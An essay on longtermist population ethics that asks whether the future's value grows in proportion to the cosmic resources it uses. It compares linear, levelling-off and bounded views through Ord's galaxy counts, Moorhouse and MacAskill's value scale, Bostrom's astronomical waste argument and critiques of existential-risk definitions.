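# Is the value of the future proportional to the resources it uses?

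## Cosmic resources and how the value of a future is measured

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present decisions on the far future deserve great moral weight. A civilisation that spread to other stars would have far more matter and energy than one that stayed at home, and could support more people, or people with longer and richer lives. Much of the writing on longtermism assumes that doubling the resources put to good use doubles the value. If that is right, a flourishing civilisation that stayed in the solar system, or even one that filled a galaxy, would achieve almost none of the possible value. Critics reply that value levels off as a civilisation grows. Some writers think that dividing the resources could largely satisfy both sides.

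Whether the value of the future is proportional to the resources it uses affects how people who want to improve the long-term future should spend their effort. Preventing human extinction comes first if survival alone secures most of the possible value, but improving the futures in which humanity survives may be just as important if survival typically secures very little of it. Answering the question requires an estimate of how much matter and energy there is, and a scale for comparing a small good future with a vast one.

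### What a civilisation from Earth could reach

The accessible resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. On the standard model of cosmology, they are finite even if the universe is infinite, because space is expanding. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated where the limit lies in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

Gravity holds galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, but the distances between clusters are growing at an accelerating rate. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy spread through all of space. No spacecraft or light signal leaving Earth today can reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the remaining distance grows faster than even light can close it. Nothing anyone on Earth does from now on can affect those galaxies. Astronomers can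 see regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away, because the light now arriving left when those regions were far closer. Less than 5% of the galaxies within that larger sphere are still within reach.

Ord estimates that there are about 20 billion galaxies inside the boundary. An estimate of the density of galaxies gives 17.5 billion, which he rounds up to reflect the uncertainty. These galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether longtermists should care only about preventing catastrophe, gives roughly 10^22 accessible star systems, which is in the middle of that range.

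Both counts are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. They use the boundary for light, but a spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of light speed would get only a tenth as far. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it could reach only a thousandth as much matter. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or thin gas between the galaxies, which may be too diffuse to collect. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, but waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the total. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, instead counted the potential lives lost to delay and found the number enormous.

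The limit also depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. When Ord wrote, measurements of dark energy agreed with the standard model to within about 10%, but they could not rule out the alternatives. If the acceleration is temporary or a measurement error, there might be no finite limit on the number of galaxies a civilisation could reach. Ord suspects that the usable resources would still be finite, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives and other civilisations would eventually claim their own regions. The argument needs a finite total, because it makes no sense to speak of using a small fraction of an unlimited quantity.

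### Two futures and their shares

A future's share is the fraction of accessible resources that its inhabitants put to good use. This share can be small.

The first comes from *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) of the research organisation Forethought. It describes a society called Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, and they choose freely among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering the world, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. People may live beyond Earth if they wish, but the society stays within the solar system.

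One star system out of 10^22 is a share of 10^-22. This overstates the society's actual share, because it counts all of the Sun's resources. By Ord's figures, Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light.

The second example is a civilisation that fills the Milky Way, uses all of it well and goes no further. If the Milky Way is treated as an average galaxy, its share is one in 20 billion, or 5 × 10^-11. By these counts, an average galaxy has 500 billion star systems, so the second civilisation has 500 billion times the resources of the first.

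The Milky Way is brighter than the average galaxy, and the Sun is brighter than most stars. Ord also estimates the power available at each scale, and both shares are larger by that measure. They are larger still if spacecraft are slow, because the total is then smaller.

| Future | Share by number of stars or galaxies | Share by power | Share by number, at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
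| Common-sense utopia | 10^-22 | 10^-20 | 10^-19 |
| Milky Way civilisation | 5 × 10^-11 | 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-8 |

Applying both corrections at once would still leave the Milky Way civilisation with only about one millionth of the total.

### Putting a number on value

A share measures size. Value needs a scale of its own, because the link between the two is the point in dispute.

On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. The best feasible future is one in which things go exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the ways the future might turn out, rather than the best future imaginable.

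The value of any other future comes from comparing it with a gamble. Take a future that is better than extinction but worse than the best feasible future, and compare getting it for certain with a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The lottery is better when p is close to 1, and the certain future is better when p is close to 0. At some p in between, the two are equally good. The lottery's expected value at that point is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the value of the future is also p.

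A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a fifty-fifty chance of the best feasible future or extinction. A future worth 10^-22 would be exactly as good as a 1 in 10^22 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Many people find that trade absurd for any decent society. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. If a fifty-fifty chance of a dystopia or the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction, the dystopia is worth −1.

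Such a scale makes it possible to compare different ways of improving the future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the future would then be worth 0.1. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Raising the value of the surviving future to 1 without changing the risk would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1, and defending any such figure requires a position on how value relates to resources.

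The scale does not suit every moral view. It requires a ranking of prospects (outcomes with probabilities attached) that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
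- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, so long as the remaining possibilities are identical.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a scale of expected value can represent any ranking that meets these conditions. Choosing the 0 and the 1 fixes every other number on the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

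Some moral views reject one or more of the axioms. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention views on which certain prospects cannot be compared, which violates completeness. Continuity fails if no amount of happiness can make up for a single life of torture, because any chance of torture, however small, then makes a gamble worse than a certain outcome without it. Independence fails on views that give extra weight to certainty. People who hold such views can still think that one future falls far short of another, but they cannot always say by what fraction.

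The axioms do not assume consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. Someone can rank outcomes as the axioms require and still think it wrong to kill an innocent person to bring about the best outcome.

### Linear, levelling-off and bounded views

Moral views that fit the scale can differ on how much value additional resources can add. People could waste any amount of resources, so the comparison uses the greatest value they could achieve with a given amount.

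On a linear view, the greatest achievable value is proportional to the resources available. On a levelling-off view, each further unit of resources adds less value than the last. A levelling-off view is bounded if it has a ceiling that value can never exceed, but some have no ceiling. For example, if value grew with the square root of resources, four times the resources would bring only twice the value, but enough resources could still produce any amount of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider views on which value grows faster than resources, but dismiss them as very implausible.

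The difference is easiest to see on a graph whose horizontal axis runs from no resources to all accessible resources, and whose vertical axis runs from a value of 0 to a value of 1. Assuming the best feasible future uses nearly all of those resources, a linear view is a straight diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right. A levelling-off view is a curve between the same two corners that rises steeply at first and then more slowly, staying above the diagonal. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, which is the extreme case, the curve rises sharply beside the left edge and is almost flat after that. If the graph were a metre wide, the Milky Way civilisation would lie about half the width of an atom from that edge, and Common-sense utopia would lie far closer still. The views differ in how high the line has risen by those points.

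*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for one kind of bounded view. It starts from the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, and passes that sum through a function f:

V = f(w1 + w2 + … + wn)

Here w1 is the wellbeing of the first person, w2 that of the second, and so on, while f is a function that always increases but has an upper limit. The paper's example is the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches 1 without reaching it. One unit of total wellbeing gives 0.76 of the upper limit, two units give 0.96 and four give 0.999. On this view, extra happy people always make the world better, but eventually by very little. The formula does not specify how much wellbeing counts as one unit. The curve flattens within a single solar system if the unit is small, but with a large enough unit it is still almost straight after a billion galaxies, and the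 bounded view is hard to tell from a linear one.

### Near-zero does not mean worthless

On a linear view, a future that uses some fraction of cosmic resources can achieve at most that fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia can therefore achieve at most 10^-22 of that value, and the Milky Way civilisation at most 5 × 10^-11, so both are near-zero.

That is a statement about a ratio. If Common-sense utopia lasted for a billion years and its people lived for a hundred, about 10^18 people would have wonderfully happy lives, several million times the number of humans born so far. The possibility of a larger civilisation would not make those lives any worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that futures which score badly on their scale could be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms", and MacAskill makes the same point about futures that are far better than the present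 world but still fall radically short of what humanity could achieve. The ratio can also change while the society stays the same. If engineers discovered that no spacecraft could ever exceed a tenth of light speed, the linear value of Common-sense utopia would rise a thousandfold, to 10^-19, without making anyone there better off.

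## The view that value grows in proportion to resources

The near-zero values of Common-sense utopia and the Milky Way civilisation follow from a short argument:

1. Twice the resources can support twice as many equally good lives.
2. Each life adds its full value to the world, whatever else exists.
3. So the greatest achievable value is proportional to the resources available.
4. The best feasible future puts nearly all the accessible resources to nearly the best possible use.
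5. So a future's value cannot exceed its share by more than a small margin.

Let V(r) be the greatest value a civilisation could achieve with resources r. If n times the resources support n times the lives, and each life adds its full value, then V(nr) = n × V(r). Using all 20 billion accessible galaxies well would then produce 20 billion times as much value as using one. If the best feasible future comes close to that total, the Milky Way civilisation and Common-sense utopia can achieve a fraction of its value little larger than the fraction of the resources they use.

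The limits assume that the best feasible future uses all accessible resources. But that future is at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things might turn out, so it may use less. If it used only a millionth of them, the limits would be a million times higher, at 10^-16 for Common-sense utopia and 5 × 10^-5 for the Milky Way civilisation. Both would still be near zero. But if humanity had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever spreading beyond its own galaxy, the 99.99th percentile future would fit inside the Milky Way, and a civilisation that used the whole galaxy well would be worth about 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if humanity survives, widespread settlement of other star systems is feasible and even likely. The value of the Milky Way civilisation is near zero only if settling other galaxies is a realistic prospect too.

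### Does twice the matter support twice as much life?

The simplest reason to expect the number of good lives to grow in proportion to matter and energy is that what people do in one place can be repeated in another. If one galaxy can support a certain number of good lives, people in a similar galaxy can support as many by doing the same things. Each person may benefit less and less from extra resources, but a civilisation can avoid that problem by using them to support more people.

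Lengthening lives is a less certain way to make value grow in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that wellbeing over a lifetime may rise more slowly than the length of the life, in which case the total view would favour many shorter lives over a few very long ones. But the argument for proportional value requires only one good use of resources that a civilisation can keep repeating.

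Physics suggests a similar rule for minds that run on computers. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends only on the temperature. A civilisation with energy E, working at temperature T, can therefore erase at most N bits, where

N = E / (kT ln 2)

and k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that relates temperature to energy. At a given temperature, doubling the energy doubles the number of bits.

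Bostrom relied on this kind of scaling in his 2003 estimate of potential lives. He multiplied the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which contains the Milky Way, by 10^42 operations a second, one estimate of the computing power that advanced technology could draw from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations a second, so this would be enough for 10^38 minds at once, or about 10^38 lives a century. A more cautious version of the estimate assumes no digital minds and 10 billion biological humans around each star, which gives 10^23 people. In both versions, each star adds the same number of lives. The supercluster contains only about a billionth of the accessible stars, so on a linear view even a civilisation that filled it would have near-zero value compared with one that filled them all.

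Value is unlikely to be exactly proportional to resources. MacAskill accepts that larger civilisations can gain from specialisation and trade, so doubling their resources may more than double what they achieve. He assumes that these gains make little difference at very large scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere. Distance is a good reason to accept this assumption, since light takes about 2.5 million years to travel between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which leaves little scope for dividing work between them.

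Galaxies also differ in how productive they are, so if settlers took the richest first, each further galaxy would yield less. But the Milky Way would have to be about 20 billion times as productive as the average galaxy to provide half of all achievable value. So even large errors in the physical scaling need not change the conclusion that a civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only a small share of that value.

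When a civilisation uses its energy may matter as well as how much it has. By Landauer's formula, the same energy allows more computation at a lower temperature, and the universe is cooling. A civilisation might therefore shut down for a very long time and do most of its computing later. MacAskill mentions this idea but notes that researchers dispute the details. If it works, it would raise the potential of every galaxy, so a civilisation in one galaxy would still have only a tiny part of the total.

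People who hold the total view might also get diminishing returns from resources if they hope to produce an infinite amount of value. They would want to maximise their probability of succeeding and would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to that probability. MacAskill raises this case and two like it, which involve bargaining with distant civilisations or with beings who might be simulating our world. He is not sure that the returns would fall. Anyone who could produce infinite value might still want to produce as much as possible, and would then want every galaxy.

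Potential value can also grow much faster than linearly over time while staying proportional to resources. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models a civilisation that keeps settling new star systems in every direction. Its radius grows steadily, so its volume grows with the cube of time. After twice as long, it has eight times the volume and, in the model, eight times the potential value. Each unit of resources is still worth the same, so the model is linear in resources. Tarsney compares it with a second model in which humanity stays on Earth and eventually stops growing.

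If value grew faster than resources, a small civilisation would do even worse. For example, if value grew with the square of resources, the fraction of possible value that a future could achieve would be at most the square of its share of resources, which is 2.5 × 10^-21 for the Milky Way civilisation and 10^-44 for Common-sense utopia. MacAskill calls such views "ultra-fanatical" because they favour accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

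### Whose life counts for less?

The linear view holds that a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. Physics cannot settle this, so the view relies on separability, the principle that the value added by one part of the world does not depend on what exists in the unaffected parts. If separability is correct and a civilisation can settle one more galaxy without affecting anyone elsewhere, the new galaxy adds the same value whether it is the second or the 20-billionth. When the galaxies are alike, total value therefore grows in proportion to their number.

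Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the converse also holds at large enough scales, where only linear views are separable. Anyone who thinks that value levels off must therefore accept that the value of settling one galaxy depends on what exists in others.

The words "at large enough scales" are needed because people can create some goods only together. A friendship needs two people and a culture needs many, so the value of a village is not simply the total value of each villager living alone. A linear view can account for this by treating a planet, or even a galaxy, as the smallest unit whose value doesn't depend on anything outside it. Separability is also compatible with places affecting one another in practice. MacAskill gives the example of a product whose usefulness to the world economy depends on how much of it people already have. Separability concerns the value that remains after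 accounting for such effects.

People who defend the linear view sometimes ask critics whose life counts for less. Suppose two galaxies, one populated later than the other, have equally large and equally happy populations that never have any contact. If the two together are worth less than twice as much as one alone, some lives would have to count for less, even though no one is less happy. Giving less weight to the newer galaxy looks arbitrary. Giving less weight to both means that lives in the older galaxy matter less because strangers now exist who will never affect them.

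A critic can answer that nobody has to count for less than anyone else. Suppose value equaled the square root of the number of happy people. Four people would be worth 2 units and three about 1.73, so losing any one of the four would reduce the total by about 0.27. That is less than the 1 unit a single person would contribute alone, but it is the same for all four.

That answer deals with the charge of favouritism, but on the square-root view, people deciding how much to give up to save a distant planet would still need to know how many others live in the rest of the universe. Supporters of the linear view find this hard to believe, since those others may be billions of light years away and unaffected by the decision.

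Bostrom calls a view aggregative if it does not count one person's welfare for less just because many other happy people exist. He argues that some non-utilitarians hold such views too. Someone might think a good life consists of meaningful relationships, noble character, self-expression and the appreciation of beauty, and still think each such life adds its full value. Bostrom also assumes that goods do not lose value merely because they are in the future, although he thinks his conclusion could hold even with some discounting.

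A moral view can be only partly aggregative. Diversity, for example, may increase more slowly as a population grows, because each new person is less likely to add something new. Bostrom claims that a similar conclusion still follows if at least "some significant component of the good" is sufficiently aggregative, though he does not calculate how large that component must be. His claim matters because many people value several things and may find that one of them has no natural limit.

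All of this assumes that adding happy people makes the world better, which is controversial, as Southan notes in a summary of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. One common worry is that this assumption would oblige people to have as many children as possible. Chappell replies in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that no such duty follows. Someone who rejects demanding duties to help strangers can still think that helping them is good. Similarly, people can be free not to have children even if a happy new life would be good.

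### Average wellbeing and the very efficient individual

On average utilitarianism, the value of a population is the average wellbeing of its members, so twenty billion galaxies of equally happy people are no better than one such galaxy. This doesn't show that value levels off as resources grow, because the linear view concerns the greatest achievable value, and a civilisation could use the resources differently. The way to raise the average as far as possible may be to give nearly everything to very few people.

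Suppose that one individual's wellbeing could grow in proportion to the resources that the individual receives. Let N be the number of people who have lived so far, w their average wellbeing, and a the wellbeing that the new individual gets from each unit of resources. If this individual is the only new person and receives resources r, average wellbeing across history is

(N × w + a × r) / (N + 1)

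If humanity had died out beforehand, the average would have stayed at w. Subtracting w leaves (a × r − w) / (N + 1), which is the value of the future compared with extinction. Since N, w and a are fixed, this value increases linearly with r. Once a × r is much larger than w, doubling the resources almost exactly doubles the value.

No single being could gather the resources of 20 billion galaxies, many of which will eventually lose all contact with each other. One such being in each galaxy would do nearly as well, because roughly 100 billion people have lived so far and 20 billion more would increase the number of people in the average by only a fifth. The Milky Way civilisation, with one such being, would be worth about 6 × 10^-11 instead of 5 × 10^-11, which average utilitarians would still rate as near zero.

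The result depends on whether one individual's wellbeing can keep growing in this way. In 2003, Bostrom asked a closely related question about what people alive now could gain from settling the cosmos. He considered a person-affecting utilitarian, who cares about people who exist or will exist but does not think that creating extra happy people is good in itself. If nobody alive today will benefit from cosmic resources, extinction would cut each life short by perhaps 40 years on average, which would be a huge disaster but roughly comparable with world poverty or disease. If some people might live long enough to benefit, the possible gain depends on how much good vast resources could do for one person.

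Present experience suggests that extra resources soon stop making a person's life much better. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But Bostrom thinks that advanced technology could greatly extend people's lives and expand their mental powers, and he sees no clear reason why the benefits must fall sharply beyond some point. A life of billions of happy years is perhaps the easiest example to imagine. If the value of a life does level off, so does the value that average utilitarianism assigns to the future. A small society whose members all had nearly ideal lives could come close to a value of 1.

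### Why delay is cheap and staying home is ruinous

Bostrom estimates that each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 every second. Even his cautious estimate, which counts only biological humans, is more than 10 trillion a second. He concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, although these figures seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

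His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically hasten or delay expansion only by years or decades. Suppose that a civilisation could use its resources at a steady rate for T years. Starting t years late would lose a fraction t/T of the value. Raising the probability of never expanding at all by an amount d would lose a fraction of about d. The two losses are equal when

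t = d × T

If d is one percentage point and T is a billion years, t is 10 million years. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom values a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. Ord's count of receding galaxies supports waiting even more strongly, because it would take nearly 70 million years for 1% of them to move out of reach.

The same reasoning makes permanent confinement almost as bad as extinction. The following figures assume a linear view and a usable period of a billion years.

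| Event | Share of achievable value lost |
|---|---|
| Expansion starts a century late | 0.00001% |
| Expansion starts 10 million years late | 1% |
| Civilisation never leaves the Milky Way | 99.999999995% |
| Civilisation never leaves the solar system | All but 10^-22 of the total |
| Extinction | 100% |

Starting a century late would mean 10^38 fewer lives in a single supercluster, but that is a tiny proportion of the total. On this view, a civilisation using all the accessible resources would lose as much value by starting 18 days late as the Milky Way civilisation has in total. Starting about three millionths of a second late would lose as much value as Common-sense utopia has.

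These comparisons depend on caring about all potential lives equally. Bostrom points out that person-affecting utilitarians have more reason to hurry, because people alive today could die before the benefits arrive. They would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the certainty that some people will die of old age during the delay.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Many people take "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, but Bostrom's definition is wider. In 2003 he included any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Three of them concern futures in which humanity survives for at least some time after things go wrong, or reaches an advanced stage first:

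- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and then permanently ruins them.

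The remaining class is extinction before technological maturity.

A thriving society that never left the solar system could count as permanent stagnation if it never developed the technology to leave, or as flawed realisation if it had the technology but chose not to use it. Bostrom's category of flawed realisation includes futures in which a mature civilisation achieves only a small part of its potential value. On a linear view, Common-sense utopia is one of these futures, however happy its people are.

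Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an existential catastrophe as a future of near-zero value. On a linear view, this description, taken literally, includes Common-sense utopia if events this century made its confinement permanent. On a bounded view with a low enough ceiling, the same society would be a great success. Whether it counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on the value function.

The inhabitants of a small future might never notice a problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if making society bigger does not benefit people who already exist, most of them may not want it. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an online essay, describes a scenario in which people actively keep the future small because they prefer a less crowded universe. NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard" and refers to residents who oppose new housing near their homes. In a housing dispute, would-be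 buyers and developers can argue for building, but the people who would live in other galaxies do not exist yet, so they cannot argue for expansion.

The essay assumes something close to the total view, on which people who stay at home could destroy much of the future's value. It still describes the result as a possible utopia with no existential catastrophe. A catastrophe normally involves a sudden or decisive event, whereas people who stay at home can change their minds. Groups with higher birth rates or a stronger wish to expand might also become the majority over time. A 30-year generation that waited would lose only about 90 galaxies, which is almost nothing, but if every generation waited, nearly everything would be lost.

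### From a ranking to a duty

Critics object that this way of defining catastrophe builds in a contested moral view. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they trace to total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance human beings). On this approach, failing to achieve the vast potential value of a technologically advanced future is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Cremer and Kemp think that these values don't represent what most people believe, and that existing ways of studying existential risk may even increase harm. The 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk* describes the field as the study of human extinction and global catastrophes, which few people would expect to include a future where a hundred billion people live happily in the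 solar system.

Others worry about what the definition could justify. According to an essay from CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, any political movement that held back techno-utopian aims would count as an existential risk under Bostrom's wording. The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that people could use the idea that almost all value lies in the distant future to excuse terrible harm to those alive today.

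Supporters of the linear view can reply that ranking outcomes does not by itself create a duty to expand. It might be better if a civilisation filled 20 billion galaxies, but still wrong to coerce anyone into helping. MacAskill makes this point about dangerous gambles. A person can think a gamble has the higher expected value and still accept a rule against taking it.

Some longtermists think that when the difference in value between outcomes is very large, moral constraints and personal freedoms tend to become insignificant, so people ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*. With 20 billion galaxies at stake, the principle would leave little room for those constraints and freedoms. Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting it.

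Mogensen also draws on the non-identity problem, a puzzle about choices that affect who will be born. Such a choice can make the future worse without making it worse for anyone in particular. Staying in the solar system seems to be such a choice, because the people who would have lived elsewhere never exist and so have no complaint. He thinks such cases give plausible grounds for doubting that longtermists can infer what people ought to do from what would be best.

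These replies are effective against the charge that a linear view must demand conquest or sacrifice, but they do less to answer Cremer and Kemp. Governments and charitable foundations often choose between projects that violate nobody's rights, and they can decide which to fund by ranking outcomes, without any appeal to duty. If the people who set the priorities rank Common-sense utopia almost level with extinction, their disagreement with most other people matters.

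The distinction between rankings and duties does not make the ranking itself easier to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of Common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is worth about 10^-5 as much as a near-best future, which is 10^17 times as much as the guaranteed utopia. Someone who holds that view can still refuse the gamble on principle, but MacAskill thinks there is something intuitively wrong with rating it so highly.

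## The view that value levels off

A linear valuer who ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future above a guaranteed Common-sense utopia has to explain why nearly everyone else would choose the guarantee. One explanation is that other people are right to think a vast future is better than a small, excellent one, but by much less than its size suggests.

### Refusing the gamble

On a linear view, a gamble between extinction and an ideal civilisation that uses all accessible resources is better than a guaranteed Common-sense utopia if the chance of the ideal civilisation is above 1 in 10^22. That is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 73 times in a row.

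A gamble with much better odds can still seem unacceptable. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares a guaranteed Common-sense utopia with a gamble that offers a 0.1% chance of an even better future and otherwise leads to painless extinction. According to the paper, the common-sense intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify the gamble. Anyone who refuses a 0.1% chance of the best feasible future must think Common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.001 times as much as that future, which is 10^19 times its value on the linear view.

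MacAskill put forward a milder case in an online symposium in March 2025. A society must choose between a guaranteed Common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is twice as good as the guarantee, because 0.1 × 20 = 2. MacAskill finds it hard to accept that anyone should take the gamble. Distrust of astronomical numbers cannot explain his reaction, since the case has none. He regards such gambles as the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism, although he thinks views on which value levels off have serious problems too.

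Some levelling-off views favour taking at least one of these gambles. The table gives each gamble's expected value as a multiple of the guaranteed utopia's value, so a gamble is worth taking if its figure is above 1. The bounded view in the last column assumes that Common-sense utopia already has half the maximum possible value.

| Gamble, with extinction otherwise | Linear view | Square-root view | Bounded view |
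|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 in 10^22 chance of an ideal cosmos | Just over 1 | 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-22 |
| 0.1% chance of an ideal cosmos | 10^19 | 10^8 | 0.002 |
| 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size | 2 | 0.45 | At most 0.2 |

If value grew with the square root of resources, the society should turn down the larger utopia but accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for the ideal cosmos. Only the bounded view matches common sense in every row of the table.

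Part of the reluctance may come from the fact that extinction kills the people alive at the time and ends everything they care about, rather than from size. Another version of the gamble reduces this concern by putting extinction a few hundred years away, so that nobody making the choice would live to see it. MacAskill's intuition still strongly favours the guarantee in that version.

There is little evidence about other people's intuitions. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions straw polls in which people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. These polls were about a single life rather than the size of a population, and the paper concedes that a simple desire not to die could explain the answers.

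The intuition may also be unreliable. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) cites Baron and Greene (1996) on how badly untutored intuition performs when the options involve large numbers of people. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest another source of error. People tend to think that some good just within reach would give them nearly everything they want, and then raise their standards once they have it. If the citizens of Common-sense utopia did the same, they would see much more room for improvement than we do. These doubts weaken the judgement about the ideal cosmos more than the one about the larger utopia, because twenty is not hard to grasp and the lives in both utopias are equally good.

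### When each extra person adds less

If extra people matter less once a population is large, refusing the gamble makes sense. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) observed that many people think adding people has more value when a population is small than when it is large, even apart from any effect on people who already exist. He compared this to the way people will go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because there are so few. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng developed a similar view in 1989.

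These views are a compromise between the total view and average utilitarianism, each of which has a well-known difficulty. The total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains this as the claim that however happy a population is, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Average utilitarianism avoids that result but has implausible implications for small populations. If Adam and Eve were the only people, each with a wellbeing of 100, creating a hundred more people with a wellbeing of 99 would lower the average to about 99.02, so average utilitarians must say that it would make the world worse.

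Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, offered a simple formula for a compromise. It ranks people from the happiest down and gives each a little less weight than the one before:

V = u1 + u2/r + u3/r^2 + … + un/r^(n−1)

Here u1 is the wellbeing of the happiest person, u2 that of the next, and r is a number slightly above 1. People whose lives are worse than nothing go into a second sum of the same form, starting with the worst off. If everyone has the same positive wellbeing k, the total can never exceed

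k / (1 − 1/r)

With r at 1.01, the ceiling is 101 times k, and 70 people are enough to reach half of it. A realistic ceiling for human populations needs an r far closer to 1, but this example still shows how the formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The total value of any number of people with a wellbeing of 1 is less than 101, while that of two people with a wellbeing of 100 is 199.

The formula alone does not guarantee that value levels off as resources grow. Because the happiest person always counts in full, there must also be a limit on how good a single life can be, as with average utilitarianism.

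In *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987), James Hudson replied to Hurka that the compromise is no improvement on the views it combines. In Sider's account of the argument, someone creates a hermit who has a good life and never meets anybody. The hermit lowers the average if there were many ancient Egyptians who lived much better lives, and raises it if the Egyptians were miserable. So on both average utilitarianism and Hurka's theory, whether it was wrong to create the hermit can depend on how people felt thousands of years ago.

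Sider showed that his formula avoids the problem in this case, because adding a happy person always increases the total. He did not endorse it, though, because with two hermits the ranking can still depend on the ancient Egyptians. Take r as 1.01 again, and suppose we can create either hermits with wellbeing of 60 and 20 or hermits with 45 and 40. If nobody else ever exists, the more equal pair is better, by 84.6 to 79.8. Now add a hundred ancient Egyptians with a wellbeing of 30 each, whom neither choice affects. They rank between the two unequal hermits, which reduces the weight of the worse-off one, but they rank below both of the equal hermits, whose weights stay the same. The unequal pair is now better, by 1,958.2 to 1,956.7.

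Sider also worried about distributive justice. Since happier people get more weight, it is better for two people to have welfare levels of 100 and 0 than 50 each. Other formulas avoid this, but no theory of population can avoid every counterintuitive result, because impossibility theorems show that certain sets of principles, each of which looks obvious, cannot all be true. Supporters of the total view, for example, have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so a counterexample alone is not enough to refute the compromise.

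### When variety runs out

A civilisation might also run out of new things to do. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that extra years can add only a limited amount of value to a life. Technology might alter people's minds so that they never felt bored, but in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom discusses a version of the problem that this would not solve. They could still exhaust what is objectively interesting, and their lives might then be less valuable than they seemed from the inside. For example, only one mathematician can be the first to prove a theorem, however many galaxies people live in.

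The same idea applies to whole lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal. If near-duplicates add little, value depends on how many worthwhile kinds of life there are. Suppose there are K kinds, and each new life is equally likely to be any of them. After n lives, the expected number of kinds that someone has lived is about

K × (1 − e^(−n/K))

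Once there have been as many lives as there are kinds of life, people have lived about 63% of the kinds. After five times that many lives, they have lived over 99%. If only new kinds add value, using more galaxies after that adds almost nothing.

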